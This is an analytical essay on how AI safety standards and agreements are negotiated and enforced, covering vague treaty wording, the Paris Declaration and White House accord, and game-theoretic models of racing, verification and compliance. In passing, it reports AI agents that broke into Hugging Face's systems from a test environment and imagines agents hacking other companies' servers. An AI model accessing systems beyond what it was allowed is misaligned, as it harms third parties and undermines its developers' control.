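| Consents needed | Party that sets the limit | Highest standard that can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Five | State A | Just under 3 |
| Four | Company D | Just under 5 |
| Three | State B | Just under 7 |

If a single party could be outvoted, the others could adopt a standard at the median. State A could tolerate being outvoted more easily in ISO than in a treaty organisation, because ISO's standards are voluntary and it could ignore this one. That is partly why ISO can use a lower voting threshold. ISO committees also try to resolve objections before they vote, so a determined minority can delay a draft even without the votes to block it.

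Roberts and Ziosi explain that a company that follows the AI standards from CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, will be presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act. Many of these standards derive from work at ISO and the IEC. This presumption of compliance gives companies and national delegations more reason to argue over each requirement than they would have with a purely voluntary standard.

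The European Commission asked for the standards by the end of April 2025, but the responsible committee, JTC 21, missed that date. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to speed up the work. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish the most delayed drafts, and a standard that passed the enquiry, in which national bodies comment and vote, could be published without the usual second vote. The two organisations aimed to have the standards available by the end of 2026.

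A smaller drafting group has fewer people who can prolong an argument, and dropping the final vote removes a stage at which opponents could stop the text. Both measures disadvantage those outside the group, particularly if they lack the staff to respond in full at the enquiry. This is a serious concern if technology companies already dominate the process, as Corporate Europe Observatory found.

Some of the delay would have occurred even without conflicting interests. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees named the speed and complexity of AI development among the main difficulties for standards bodies, and a committee can't write a reliable test for a property that scientists don't yet know how to measure. A shorter procedure helps when experts disagree over known options, but much less when nobody has a good option to propose.

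## Why parties agree on vague wording

Parties that disagree about how strict a test should be can sign an agreement that requires "adequate testing", which avoids both a long delay and a low threshold. AI agreements contain many such phrases, and the parties' reasons for choosing them affect whether anyone is likely to act differently afterwards.

### Vagueness, ambiguity, hedges and silence

A vague term has no sharp boundary. For example, the Paris Declaration of November 2026 mentions "serious cyber and AI control incidents". An AI agent that breaks into another company's servers has clearly caused such an incident, but it is unclear whether an agent that tries once to open a forbidden website, and fails, has also caused one.

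An ambiguous term has two or more readings, each of which may be precise. If developers promise to test a model "before release", one may take "release" to mean the day the public gets the model, and another the day its first business customer does. A famous diplomatic example is UN Security Council Resolution 242, adopted after the 1967 Middle East war. The English text calls for Israeli withdrawal "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". Some governments take this to mean all the territories, and others only some of them. The French version, "des territoires", is easier to read as all of them.

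A hedge such as "where appropriate" lets a signatory avoid a commitment even when the promised act is clear. For example, "Developers shall give outside testers 30 days where appropriate" specifies the time but lets each developer decide whether to allow testers at all.

Negotiators can also leave details out. Under the White House accord of September 2026, companies are supposed to use outside auditors, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not establish a common auditor or specify a single testing method.

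Vague and ambiguous terms make a text less precise, while hedges mainly weaken the obligation. Negotiators can sharpen a vague term with a definition or a number, and resolve an ambiguity by choosing one reading. To fix a hedge, they have to delete it or let someone other than the signatory decide when it applies. Silence on an issue is the easiest of the four to overlook, because critics have no phrase to quote.

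### Three explanations and how to test them

Negotiators can bargain over how vague a text should be, as well as how strict. *Agree to Disagree?* (Kassab and Zaki, 2020) studies environmental agreements from this angle. There are three main explanations for why parties might settle on vague wording.

Parties may agree on vague wording to postpone a disagreement. The title of Jan Klabbers's lectures on the law of treaties, *Disagreement Reduced to Writing* (2025), fits this idea well. Suppose the five parties in the running example can't agree on any standard above 3. Somebody then proposes that developers test "adequately" and that an inspectorate decide later what this means. The inspectorate might choose a standard of 2 or 6.

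Compared with the fallback of 1, State A (ideal point 2) would gain 1 from the lax reading and lose 3 from the strict one. State C (ideal point 8) would gain 1 from the lax reading and 5 from the strict one. The two states also expect different things from the inspectorate.

| | Chance it gives to the strict reading | Expected gain from "adequately" | Gain from a precise standard just under 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
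| State A | 10% | 0.6 | Almost 0 |
| State C | 60% | 3.4 | Almost 2 |

Both states prefer the vague text to the precise one, although at least one of them has misjudged the inspectorate. State B and Company E would gain under either reading, and Company D would sign if it thought the lax reading was more likely. All five can therefore sign, and they will resume the argument when the inspectorate decides.

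Uncertainty about the future is a different reason for vagueness. Economists call a contract incomplete if it does not settle what the parties must do in every circumstance, and nearly all contracts are incomplete because nobody can foresee everything. A law might apply only to models that took at least 10²⁶ operations to train. If developers then learned to build equally dangerous models with a tenth of the computing power, the law would not cover them. A law that applied to "the most capable models" would. Parties who leave a term open for this reason should still want to agree on who will define it and when.

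Finally, the parties may want credit for an agreement without taking on its burdens. Leaders who attend a summit want something to announce, and a company may want to look responsible to customers and legislators. Few of the people they want to impress will read the qualifying clauses. The agreement can then have very little depth, meaning that the parties act much as they would have without it.

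Each explanation predicts a different pattern of wording.

| Explanation | Where the open wording appears | What the parties make exact | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postponed disagreement | On points the parties are known to dispute | Points they already agree on | They apply the text differently and argue about it |
| Uncertain future | On technical matters that may change | Who decides, how and by what date | They fill in the details on schedule |
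| Credit without cost | On anything that would require new effort | Things they already do | Little changes |

One clause can fit two of these patterns, and asking who would object to a precise version helps tell them apart. If one party would refuse to sign it, the parties have probably postponed a disagreement. If all of them would accept a precise version but nobody knows how to write it, uncertainty is the better explanation. If they could easily write one but none of them wants it, they probably want credit for reaching an agreement.

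### The Paris Declaration

On 9 November 2026, nine governments and nine companies signed the Paris Declaration, which the French presidency calls the Paris Call. The table sorts its main clauses by how much each one commits the signatories to do. The wording comes from the Dutch government's copy.

| Type of clause | Content | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Firm undertaking | Build mechanisms to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use | Developers |
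| Firm undertaking | Disclose models' capabilities, limitations and known risks | Developers |
| Firm undertaking | Publish the non-sensitive findings of evaluations in a standardised format and create a public repository | All signatories |
| Firm undertaking | Offer whistleblowers secure and confidential channels | Governments |
| Hedged or unfinished | Support independent evaluation of models "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" | Developers |
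| Hedged or unfinished | Comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise | All signatories |
| Hedged or unfinished | Establish a common framework for evaluating models and managing their risks | All signatories |
| Acknowledgement | The law needs to clarify who is accountable for large-scale damage | Governments |
| Acknowledgement | People can remove the safeguards from models, which is a risk | Developers |
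| Acknowledgement | There is value in exploring whether a mechanism for cooperation on incidents would help | All signatories |

Even the firm commitments leave much undecided. Developers must be able to shut a model down, but they have not agreed when they would have to. The promise covers only operations "within their control". This helps explain how Mistral and Hugging Face could sign it, since a developer cannot recall published weights. The signatories also decide for themselves which findings are too sensitive to publish. None of the commitments has a deadline, and the French presidency's communiqué added no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

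The clause on independent evaluation is the most heavily hedged. Developers will support evaluation "where appropriate", in proportion to the risk, "as appropriate", and consistently with "existing practices and arrangements". A company could read the last phrase as permission to do what it already does. Yet in another clause, all the signatories promise without any of these hedges to meet national standards with "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation". Governments that want more testing and developers that want less can therefore each cite a clause that supports their position.

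The strict-sounding promise to follow national standards requires much less in the United States, where the federal review before release is voluntary, than in the EU.

All three explanations fit part of the declaration. Governments could write an exact rule on who pays for harm that crosses borders if they agreed on one, so they probably chose weak wording on liability to postpone the decision. Governments also differ over supervision. According to Libnanews, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. The evaluation methods are uncertain for technical reasons. The signatories say the methods must keep pace with advances in the models, which no fixed list of tests could do.

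But the signatories did not set a date for the common framework or say who would draft it. Parties worried mainly about an uncertain future would have done both. The firm promises also require fairly little new work from the largest developers, several of which already publish reports on their models' capabilities and risks. The wish to postpone decisions and get credit therefore explains more of the text than uncertainty does. A published work plan with dates and a drafting body would be good evidence against this judgment.

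The flexible wording did not attract everyone. The United States, China, India and Germany are missing from the Dutch government's list of signatories, as are Google, Meta, xAI and every Chinese developer. According to NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026), the Canadian government said the declaration remained open to new signatories. Canada's list names fewer governments than the Dutch one but adds the Japanese developer Sakana AI and four non-profit groups.

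Vague wording can win over a party that dislikes a particular duty, but it is less useful with a government that objects to joint governance in principle, as the United States did at the Security Council in September.

### The White House accord

President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord on 29 September 2026. Its core statement is that "we believe each company should implement" four layers of controls and audits. Each company should monitor and control its models, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and give an independent board committee oversight of the whole system. Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* reproduces most of the text.

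Connor Martin used to work on US government agreements with companies about foreign investment. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, he argues that any government lawyer would strike "believe" and "should" because nobody can disprove a statement that uses them. A company that never hired an auditor could still truthfully say it believed companies should hire one. Martin finds the word "will" only at the end of the pact, where the companies say they "will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices".

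The accord looks somewhat stronger at its close, where the signatories say that implementing the controls and audits is critical to a safe future and that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". The most natural reading is that the companies have promised all four layers, but a company's lawyer could reply that the sentence only repeats a belief about what companies should do. Even if it is a promise, the text has no deadline and doesn't define "robust" controls or an "independent" auditor.

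Trump told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). But none of the accord's four layers involves one company checking another. Each company chooses its own auditor and reports to its own board. The companies had disagreed all summer about whether to have a joint body, and the accord leaves that dispute unresolved. This fits the explanation that parties agree on vague wording to postpone a dispute. The accord's only explicit "will" is a promise to keep talking, which also fits.

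The wish for credit probably mattered too, since the accord added little to what developers had already promised. It had some appeal as a public event, and Trump called it "almost like a constitution", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Several executives at the meeting, including Microsoft's Satya Nadella, did not sign. Microsoft signed the Paris Declaration six weeks later, so it was evidently willing to join a voluntary text.

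Some evidence also suggests that the signatories meant to fill in the details later. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Mark Zuckerberg described the accord as "a start". The companies later made one part of the accord more precise by aiming to have board committees review compliance by 31 January 2027.

### Whether precision has grown since 2023

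In November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first international summit on AI safety. They said developers of frontier models had a particularly strong responsibility for safety, and encouraged these developers to provide "context-appropriate transparency and accountability". They did not define what was appropriate or require any government to check whether developers complied.

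The company commitments made in Seoul in May 2024 were much more precise. Sixteen companies, including Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. Each framework was to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable. If a company could not keep the risks below its thresholds, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". But each company set its own thresholds, so it could set them high enough to continue developing and deploying its models.

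| Text | Signatories | Most exact promise | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | No specific safety measure | None |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 16 companies at first | Publish a safety framework with risk thresholds | The 2025 summit in France |
| White House accord, 2026 | President Trump and six companies | Meet regularly to establish standards | None in the accord itself |
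| Paris Declaration, 2026 | Nine governments and nine companies | Build shutdown mechanisms | None |

The joint texts became more precise between Bletchley and Seoul, but progress since then has not been steady. The 2026 texts are more specific in that they deal with newer problems, such as shutdown during internal use and models that hack other systems. But the Paris Declaration names the Seoul commitments as groundwork without repeating the thresholds or the promise not to deploy a model. Governments, too, have continued to sign general texts. In the New Delhi Declaration of 2026, for example, they stressed "industry-led voluntary measures", which MeriTalk contrasts with Bletchley's focus on safety.

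The comparison is rough because different parties signed each text. Companies may also find it easier to be precise about their own procedures than governments do about a common rule. Still, frontier developers agreed to a written deadline and a stated consequence in Seoul in 2024, so the novelty of the technology can't be the only reason the 2026 texts are vague.

### What flexible wording does to conduct

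Vague clauses might still do some good if signatories made a moderate effort to follow them. Researchers have trouble isolating the effect of vague wording because negotiators usually save it for controversial subjects. If governments later neglect those subjects, the cause could be the controversy rather than the wording.

In *The Language of Compromise in International Agreements* (2016), Linos and Pegram studied the Paris Principles of 1991, which set out how countries should design national human rights institutions, such as independent commissions. They chose the Principles because states had almost no opportunity to dilute the wording, so a flexible clause was less likely to be a sign that governments had objected to it.

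Some provisions of the Principles are firm and others are flexible. A national institution "shall" have the power to promote and protect human rights, for instance, but "may" have the power to hear individual complaints. Linos and Pegram collected data on 22 institutional safeguards in 107 countries and compared how governments responded to the two kinds of provision. They also carried out case studies.

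Both democracies and authoritarian states followed the firm terms closely, even though the Principles were not legally binding. Authoritarian states either ignored the tasks described in flexible terms or reduced their efforts on them. Linos and Pegram suggest, based on the data, that including a task in flexible language may be no better than leaving it out. In a later article for a general audience, they warned that states might work on the Paris climate agreement's firm obligations, which concern emissions, at the expense of its looser ones on adapting to a warmer climate.

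If developers respond in the same way, those that signed the Paris Declaration will install shutdown mechanisms and do little about independent evaluation. They might do less evaluation than before, because they can point to the firm promises they have kept. Researchers could check this in a year or two by comparing how well the signatories have followed each clause.

The finding may not apply to AI, however. A developer that delays a model may lose customers, whereas a government that creates a human rights commission does not usually lose business to a less scrupulous neighbour. This competitive pressure could weaken the effect of firm language. The drafters of the Principles may also have used flexible terms for tasks they expected to be hard, even without pressure from governments. The drop in effort occurred in authoritarian states, while most of the governments that signed in Paris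 are democracies.

### Whether a weak standard is better than none

Supporters of vague texts argue that improving an existing agreement is easier than starting a new one. For example, governments followed the general ozone convention of 1985 with the precise Montreal Protocol in 1987. A text can also create occasions to negotiate. The White House accord commits the companies to meetings. Libnanews reports that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, plans to give AI a prominent place in Britain's 2027 G20 presidency.

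A vague term can be made precise only if the parties that benefit from it agree. Suppose the five parties in the example adopt "adequate testing" without an inspectorate, and each applies its own reading. State A then applies the standard it wants, which is 2, and will reject any stricter figure, including those just under 3 that it would have accepted before the vague text was adopted. Vague texts are easier to tighten if they name someone who can interpret them or if the parties' preferences change.

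A weak standard may also do direct harm. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models two companies developing a product. A general-purpose developer builds an AI model and chooses how much to invest in its safety. A specialist then adapts it for a particular use, such as medicine, and can add to its safety but not reduce it. Safer products earn more revenue, which the companies split in proportions they agree on in advance. Each company's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds.

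A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either company or for both. The law has strict penalties, so a company either complies or abandons the product. In the simplest version of the model, with safety as the only attribute, the two companies' profits are:

developer's profit = (developer's share × revenue) − (safety the developer adds)²

specialist's profit = (specialist's share × revenue) − (safety the specialist adds)²

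The table uses the cost and revenue values from one of Laufer and colleagues' examples, where revenue equals the final level of safety. The companies are assumed to share revenue equally.

| Legal minimum | Safety from developer | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.4 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
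| 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Without regulation, each company adds 0.25 to the product's safety, for a total of 0.50. If the law requires 0.4 from the specialist alone, the developer can stop investing in safety, because the specialist must still reach the minimum to earn anything. The developer saves more in costs than it loses in revenue, and the product ends up legal but less safe than it would have been without the law.

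With these numbers, safety falls when the minimum for the specialist is between 0.375 and 0.5. Below that range, the developer does better by continuing to invest. At 0.5 or above, the law requires at least as much safety as the companies would have provided without it. Laufer and colleagues prove that every version of the one-attribute game with quadratic costs has some minimum that lowers safety, provided both companies receive some of the revenue. Their simulations produce similar cases when developers also choose how well the product performs.

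Suitable minimums for both companies can instead raise safety and both companies' profits, as the last row shows. Each company wants the other to invest more but cannot trust a promise to do so. A law solves that problem, which may be one reason some companies ask for regulation.

The model has little bearing on the Paris Declaration or the White House accord. The harm occurs because the developer can rely on penalties to make the specialist obey the law, and neither text has penalties. Both texts also apply mainly to developers of general-purpose AI, whereas the harmful rule in the model applies only to specialists. The result is more relevant to a government that regulates how hospitals or banks use AI but does not regulate the developers. Even then, it assumes that customers pay more for safer products. If they don't, neither company has much reason to invest in safety without a law, so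 a weak law would displace less voluntary effort.

A more common objection is that a weak text can take the place of a stronger rule. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he did not object to the content of the Paris Declaration, but that such statements would not work without regulators to follow up. Duball describes the White House accord as a stopgap for federal legislation. Legislators who don't want to act can point to such a text as proof that companies are dealing with the problem.

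Whether the text has displaced legislation depends on what would have happened without it. In the American case, Trump already opposed federal legislation, and Duball reports that Congress was at an impasse, so the accord probably did not prevent a law in September 2026. The signatories also wrote that it might make sense to turn the four layers into law over time, and supporters of a bill can quote that. The accord would do more damage if Congress came close to passing a law and opponents of the law cited the companies' promises as a reason to wait.

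## What makes a commitment binding when no one can compel the parties

Precise wording makes a broken promise easier to spot but does not prevent it. No court can make the United States or China keep a promise about AI, and neither the Paris Declaration nor the White House accord contains a penalty. A commitment can still be binding if each party expects to lose more than it gains by breaking it. That depends on how tempting the breach is, how soon the others would find out, and how much the parties care about the future.

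### How the future can deter a breach

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, the two companies chose only once. Suppose instead that Companies D and E decide every three months whether to keep a testing standard. The table gives their payoffs for one period, with Company D's first.

| | Company E keeps the standard | Company E breaks the standard |
|---|---|---|
| **Company D keeps the standard** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
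| **Company D breaks the standard** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In any single period, each company does better by breaking the standard. But suppose both follow a grim trigger rule, under which each company keeps the standard until the other breaks it, and then never keeps it again. A company that breaks the standard gets 5 now and 1 in every later period, while one that keeps it gets 3 in every period.

Which is better depends on the discount factor, δ, which is what a payoff of 1 in the next period is worth today. A payoff of 1 in every period from now on is worth 1/(1 − δ). Keeping the standard is at least as good as breaking it when:

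3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 0.5. If it is, the companies can keep the standard without an inspectorate or a court. But if each expects the other to break it, both will.

The calculation assumes that each company sees a breach at once and retaliates in the next period. If a breach goes unseen for two periods, the company that commits it gets 5 twice, so the condition becomes 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ² and δ must be at least about 0.71. The table extends the calculation to longer delays and to a standard that is more tempting to break.

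| Periods before retaliation | Lowest δ if breaking the standard alone pays 5 | Lowest δ if it pays 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 8 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

With the original payoffs, retaliation deters cheating only if it begins before the value of a future payoff has fallen by half. For a company that discounts the future by 10 per cent a year, that takes about seven years, so even slow detection would deter it. But the discount factor also reflects the chance that the race will end. If the same company thinks there is a 30 per cent chance each year that somebody will win the race for good, the limit falls to about 18 months. Patience can prolong bargaining over a standard but makes the standard easier to keep afterwards, although a belief that the race is nearly over can cancel that benefit.

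### What verification can and cannot do

Verification shortens the delay before retaliation, which moves the parties up a column in the table. This can lead a company with a discount factor of 0.8 to comply with a standard it would otherwise break, but a company with a discount factor of 0.4 would break the standard even if its rival noticed immediately.

Such a company needs a heavier penalty. With the original payoffs, losing a contract worth about 1.7 in the next period would be enough to change its mind. Downs (1998) points out in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* that retaliation does not have to copy the offence. States can impose a fine, withhold a promised loan or break off talks on an unrelated subject, as long as the violator loses more than it gained. This matters for AI safety because the public would suffer most if every developer stopped testing to punish one that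 had.

Verification also can't ensure that anybody responds to a violation. The United States missed most of Japan's violations of the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the size of warships in the 1920s, but American officials knew about or suspected some of them, and domestic politics discouraged a response (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996, *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*). An AI inspectorate's report could likewise go unanswered if the government that received it depended on the offending company.

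Cooperation can also collapse because of a false alarm. If a developer's rivals mistake an innocent training run for a breach and retaliate, the developer may retaliate in turn, even though nobody cheated. Downs recommends that parties with poor information require more evidence before they act and impose a larger penalty when they do. He admits that this is politically awkward, because leaders who wait for evidence appear to ignore violations.

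### When companies race and when they hold back

The repeated game leaves out two features of AI competition. A company that gets ahead tends to stay ahead, and a disaster could harm every developer, including the one that caused it. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) analyse a race with both features. They wrote the paper in September, after Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down.

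In their model, two companies choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed slower than full speed. Whenever the more advanced company's capability is above the threshold, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The risk stays the same or grows as capability gets further above the threshold, and it continues during a pause until the threshold catches up. A company's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's.

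Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns. In the racing pattern, both companies always develop at full speed. In the pacing pattern, when both companies are at the safety threshold, they advance exactly as fast as it does and so run no risk. If one company is ahead, the other races to catch up, while the leader decides when to wait for it.

Suppose that, at full speed, a company's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 40 per cent a year, while its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 20 per cent a year. Safety advances at half of full speed. A company that slows to that pace while its rival does not gives up 20 percentage points of growth. If both slow down, each gives up only 10 points, because its rival's slower progress restores the other 10. If the annual risk is the same at any distance above the threshold, the model has three ranges.

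| Annual risk of disaster above the threshold | Patterns that can last |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | Racing only |
| 10% to 20% | Racing or pacing |
| Above 20% | Pacing only |

The general formulas for the two boundaries are:

lower boundary = (1 − g) × (α − β)

upper boundary = (1 − g) × α

Here g is the speed of safety progress as a share of full speed, α is the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profits, and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. If the risk varies with distance from the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with the constant risk that would make racing equally profitable.

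In the lowest range, both companies would rather race together than pace together, so neither can deter the other by threatening to race. A safety pledge between them would need an outside penalty to hold.

In the middle range, both companies would prefer to pace, but neither can bring that about alone. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which a company with a small lead slows down to let its rival catch up. If the rival never slows, the leader ends up with about 1.5 per cent less than if it had raced throughout. Each company's choice therefore depends on what it expects from the other, and a joint standard is probably most useful here because it can change those expectations. The companies can then sustain pacing with a grim trigger, under which both race for ever if either departs from the agreed speed.

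In the highest range, a company gains from slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, so permanent racing cannot last.

The boundaries in the invented example are alarmingly high. The two companies would race even at a 5 per cent annual chance of disaster, because each counts only its own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if companies also bore some of the losses to society. Faster safety research would also help. If safety advanced at 90 per cent of full speed, the boundaries would fall to 2 and 4 per cent, because the companies would then lose little by holding back.

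The model also gives a reason to inspect companies' internal work. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a new AI model stays hidden for a fixed time before its developer deploys it, so a developer can race in secret and build a lead that it keeps after its rival finds out. Whatever the delay, pacing fails in the lowest range and survives in the highest. In the middle range, it survives only if the delay is short enough. The table applies their formula to the example, with a discount rate of 30 per cent a year.

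| Annual risk of disaster | Longest hidden period that still allows pacing |
|---|---|
| 11% | About 6 months |
| 12% | About 13 months |
| 15% | About 3 years |
| 18% | About 7 years |

Companies that see only slightly more danger than the minimum need to learn about each other's work quickly. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators embedded in a company could shorten or remove the delay. The durations in the table depend heavily on the invented growth rates, so they are not a guide to how often a real inspector should visit.

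The model probably understates the value of inspection in one respect. In the model, a hidden system creates no danger until its developer deploys it, but the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were in a test environment.

A model with two companies also leaves out much of what makes joint standards hard. If a third developer races, it sets the frontier and exposes the other two to its risk, however carefully they behave. In the model, both companies know where the safety threshold is and agree on how dangerous the technology is. If one instead puts the annual risk at 5 per cent and the other at 15, the first will race. Pacing works only if the companies start early enough. If safety is already far behind, waiting for it to catch up means years of lost growth under continuing risk, so the leader keeps racing. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United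 States and China, but governments care about military power and public opinion as well as profit.

### Why the leader may stay out

In the cases so far, the companies or states have started roughly level. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider whether a state with a lead would join an agreement at all. They analyse an agreement between two major powers based on a proposed device on AI chips that could prove how somebody had used a chip, or block forbidden uses.

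They set the value of continued cooperation at 1 and the value of losing the race, or of a catastrophe, at 0. A state gains from cheating only if its expected payoff from the race is greater than 1. The agreement is therefore stable when:

value of winning × (1 − risk of catastrophe) × chance of winning after cheating first < 1

In the main example, winning is worth 1.5 and the race carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe. Neither state cheats unless cheating gives it at least a 74 per cent chance of winning. Quick detection keeps that chance closer to 50 per cent, because the other state can respond before the cheater gains much of a lead.

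The same condition decides whether a state joins. A leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning can expect a payoff of 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 outside the agreement and 1 inside it, so it stays out. Better verification would not change its decision, because it isn't worried about being cheated. It would join if it thought the risk of catastrophe was above about 17 per cent, or if the other state offered concessions that made cooperation worth more than 1.08. Aarne and Petrie mention both possibilities, and think even such a leader might find joining worthwhile under plausible assumptions.

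Small changes in those assumptions can greatly change the odds at which cheating becomes attractive. If winning is worth 2, a state needs only a 56 per cent chance of winning. Aarne and Petrie admit that treating defeat as equal to catastrophe is unrealistic, since most governments would rather lose to a rival than be destroyed. If defeat were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the 74 per cent threshold in their main example would fall to about 68 per cent.

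President Trump's claim that the United States is far ahead and intends to stay there resembles the leader's position in this model. His government's refusal to join global institutions may therefore have little to do with whether China would comply. If so, a proposal that offered only better inspection of China would not address its objection.

Devices that only report violations leave each state free to race as soon as the agreement fails, which could make the collapse sudden and dangerous. Devices that block violations prevent this while they work. But if one state finds a way around them while its rival's chips are still locked, that state gains a larger advantage than it would under a reporting system.

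### Whether violations need help or punishment

Some scholars of international law think this attention to cheating is misplaced. In *On compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) assume that states tend to keep their agreements, and argue that nobody could measure overall compliance well enough to prove or refute this. They also argue that when a state falls short, the cause is often an ambiguous treaty, a lack of money or skilled staff, or conditions that changed too quickly for the state to adapt, rather than a decision to break the rules for its own advantage. In their view, an agreement needs only an "acceptable" level of compliance to serve its purpose.

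The managerial school recommends better ways to settle disputes, technical and financial help for parties that struggle to comply, and more transparency. Its members doubt the value of sanctions, which powerful states can impose on weak ones but not the other way round.

Downs and colleagues accept that states usually comply with treaties but dispute the reason. They argue that states may comply because they sign treaties that require little of them. They imagine a school board member who attends concerts by orchestras that have cut most of their rehearsals. She hears few mistakes and concludes that rehearsals are unnecessary, without noticing that the orchestras have switched to easier pieces. If so, high compliance gives no reason to think that states would keep a demanding treaty without enforcement.

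A simple model shows how the depth of an agreement affects the punishment needed to enforce it. Two states charge each other tariffs of 100 per cent, and each discounts the future by about 5 per cent a period. If they agree to cut tariffs by 5 per cent, the threat of returning to the old tariffs for two periods is enough to prevent cheating. Deeper cuts need longer punishments, and even the threat of a permanent return to the old tariffs would not prevent cheating on a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

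The history of arms control partly supports Downs and colleagues. SALT II, a 1979 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, would have let each side's stock of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 per cent, so it was easy to keep. The Washington Naval Treaty was far more ambitious and had many more violations. For example, it limited battle cruisers converted into aircraft carriers to 33,000 tons, but two American ships came closer to 36,000. But later treaties made deep cuts in nuclear and conventional forces without enforcement provisions. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet political system was collapsing at the time, so it is hard to say what would have happened without those treaties.

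In a more systematic test reported later, Downs and his colleagues examined 50 environmental agreements that were in force and that the United States had signed. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions or referred only to non-binding arbitration, five were too vague to classify, and ten specified sanctions, fines or domestic enforcement. They scored each agreement for its level of enforcement and for its depth, which they estimated from how much behaviour had changed since the agreement began. The two scores had a correlation of 0.74, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

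The relationship is strong, but it doesn't prove that enforcement makes deep agreements possible. Governments that care a lot about a problem may both change their behaviour and insist on penalties. The measure of depth counts all change since an agreement began as the agreement's effect, even though some states would have changed anyway. Downs calls the measure "admittedly crude". The agreements in the sample were all signed by the United States and may differ from others. Downs also advised scepticism about the data and described them as a small first step.

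The managerial school's main evidence is no stronger. Its members point out that international bodies rarely punish anyone, but a penalty would also go unused if the threat of it deterred every violation. Chayes and Chayes cite a survey of two hundred years of American foreign relations, in which the political scientist Robert Keohane found only forty interesting cases where there was serious doubt that the country would keep an inconvenient commitment. Either school could claim this finding, since the United States may have kept its word or may have avoided making promises it would regret.

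Both schools are probably right about different parts of an AI standard. A small country that misses a deadline for incident reports may need trained staff more than a fine. The Hugging Face break-in was also apparently an unintended failure of control by OpenAI. But a duty to delay a profitable release creates a clear temptation to release anyway, and help with compliance will not remove it.

Each school partly explains how ambiguous wording leads to violations. Chayes and Chayes treat ambiguity as an innocent cause that the parties can clear up by talking. Downs replies that vague wording often just postpones a dispute. Talks to clarify the wording are then likely to reopen the dispute, and until then a party can cite the ambiguity to excuse a violation.

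The dispute also affects how to read scorecards of voluntary AI commitments. *Compliance with International Agreements* (Simmons 1998) distinguishes compliance, doing what a rule says, from effectiveness, solving the problem. Members of the International Whaling Convention kept within their quotas, yet the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high. An AI company could similarly earn full marks by promising only what it already did, while a company that attempted something harder might score 60 per cent. A useful scorecard would therefore grade both whether a company kept each promise and how much it had to change to do so.

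Simmons also describes how reputation can encourage compliance without a formal penalty. If a state breaks an agreement, others may be less willing to deal with it later. Developers have a similar reason to keep their promises if governments and large customers notice whether they do. But reputation only influences those who expect to need it, and a company that believes it is about to win the AI race may not expect to.

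### When nobody knows where the danger begins

A shared fear of disaster should make enforcement easier, because a party that causes the disaster also suffers from it. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested this in a game with 400 students at a German university. Each student played once, in a group of ten.

Every student could contribute up to 20 chips to a common pool. The first ten cost €0.10 each and the other ten €1 each. Every chip in the pool earned €0.05 for each member of the group, but if the pool fell short of a threshold, everyone lost about €15. Before playing, the students proposed a target for the group and pledged their own contributions, but neither was binding.

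The researchers ran four versions of the game, with ten groups in each. In some versions the threshold was known to be 150 chips, while in others a computerised wheel chose a number from 100 to 200 after the students had contributed. The loss was either exactly €15 or an uncertain amount between €10 and €20.

| What was uncertain | Average proposed target | Average chips contributed by the group | Groups certain to avoid the loss |
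|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 152 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
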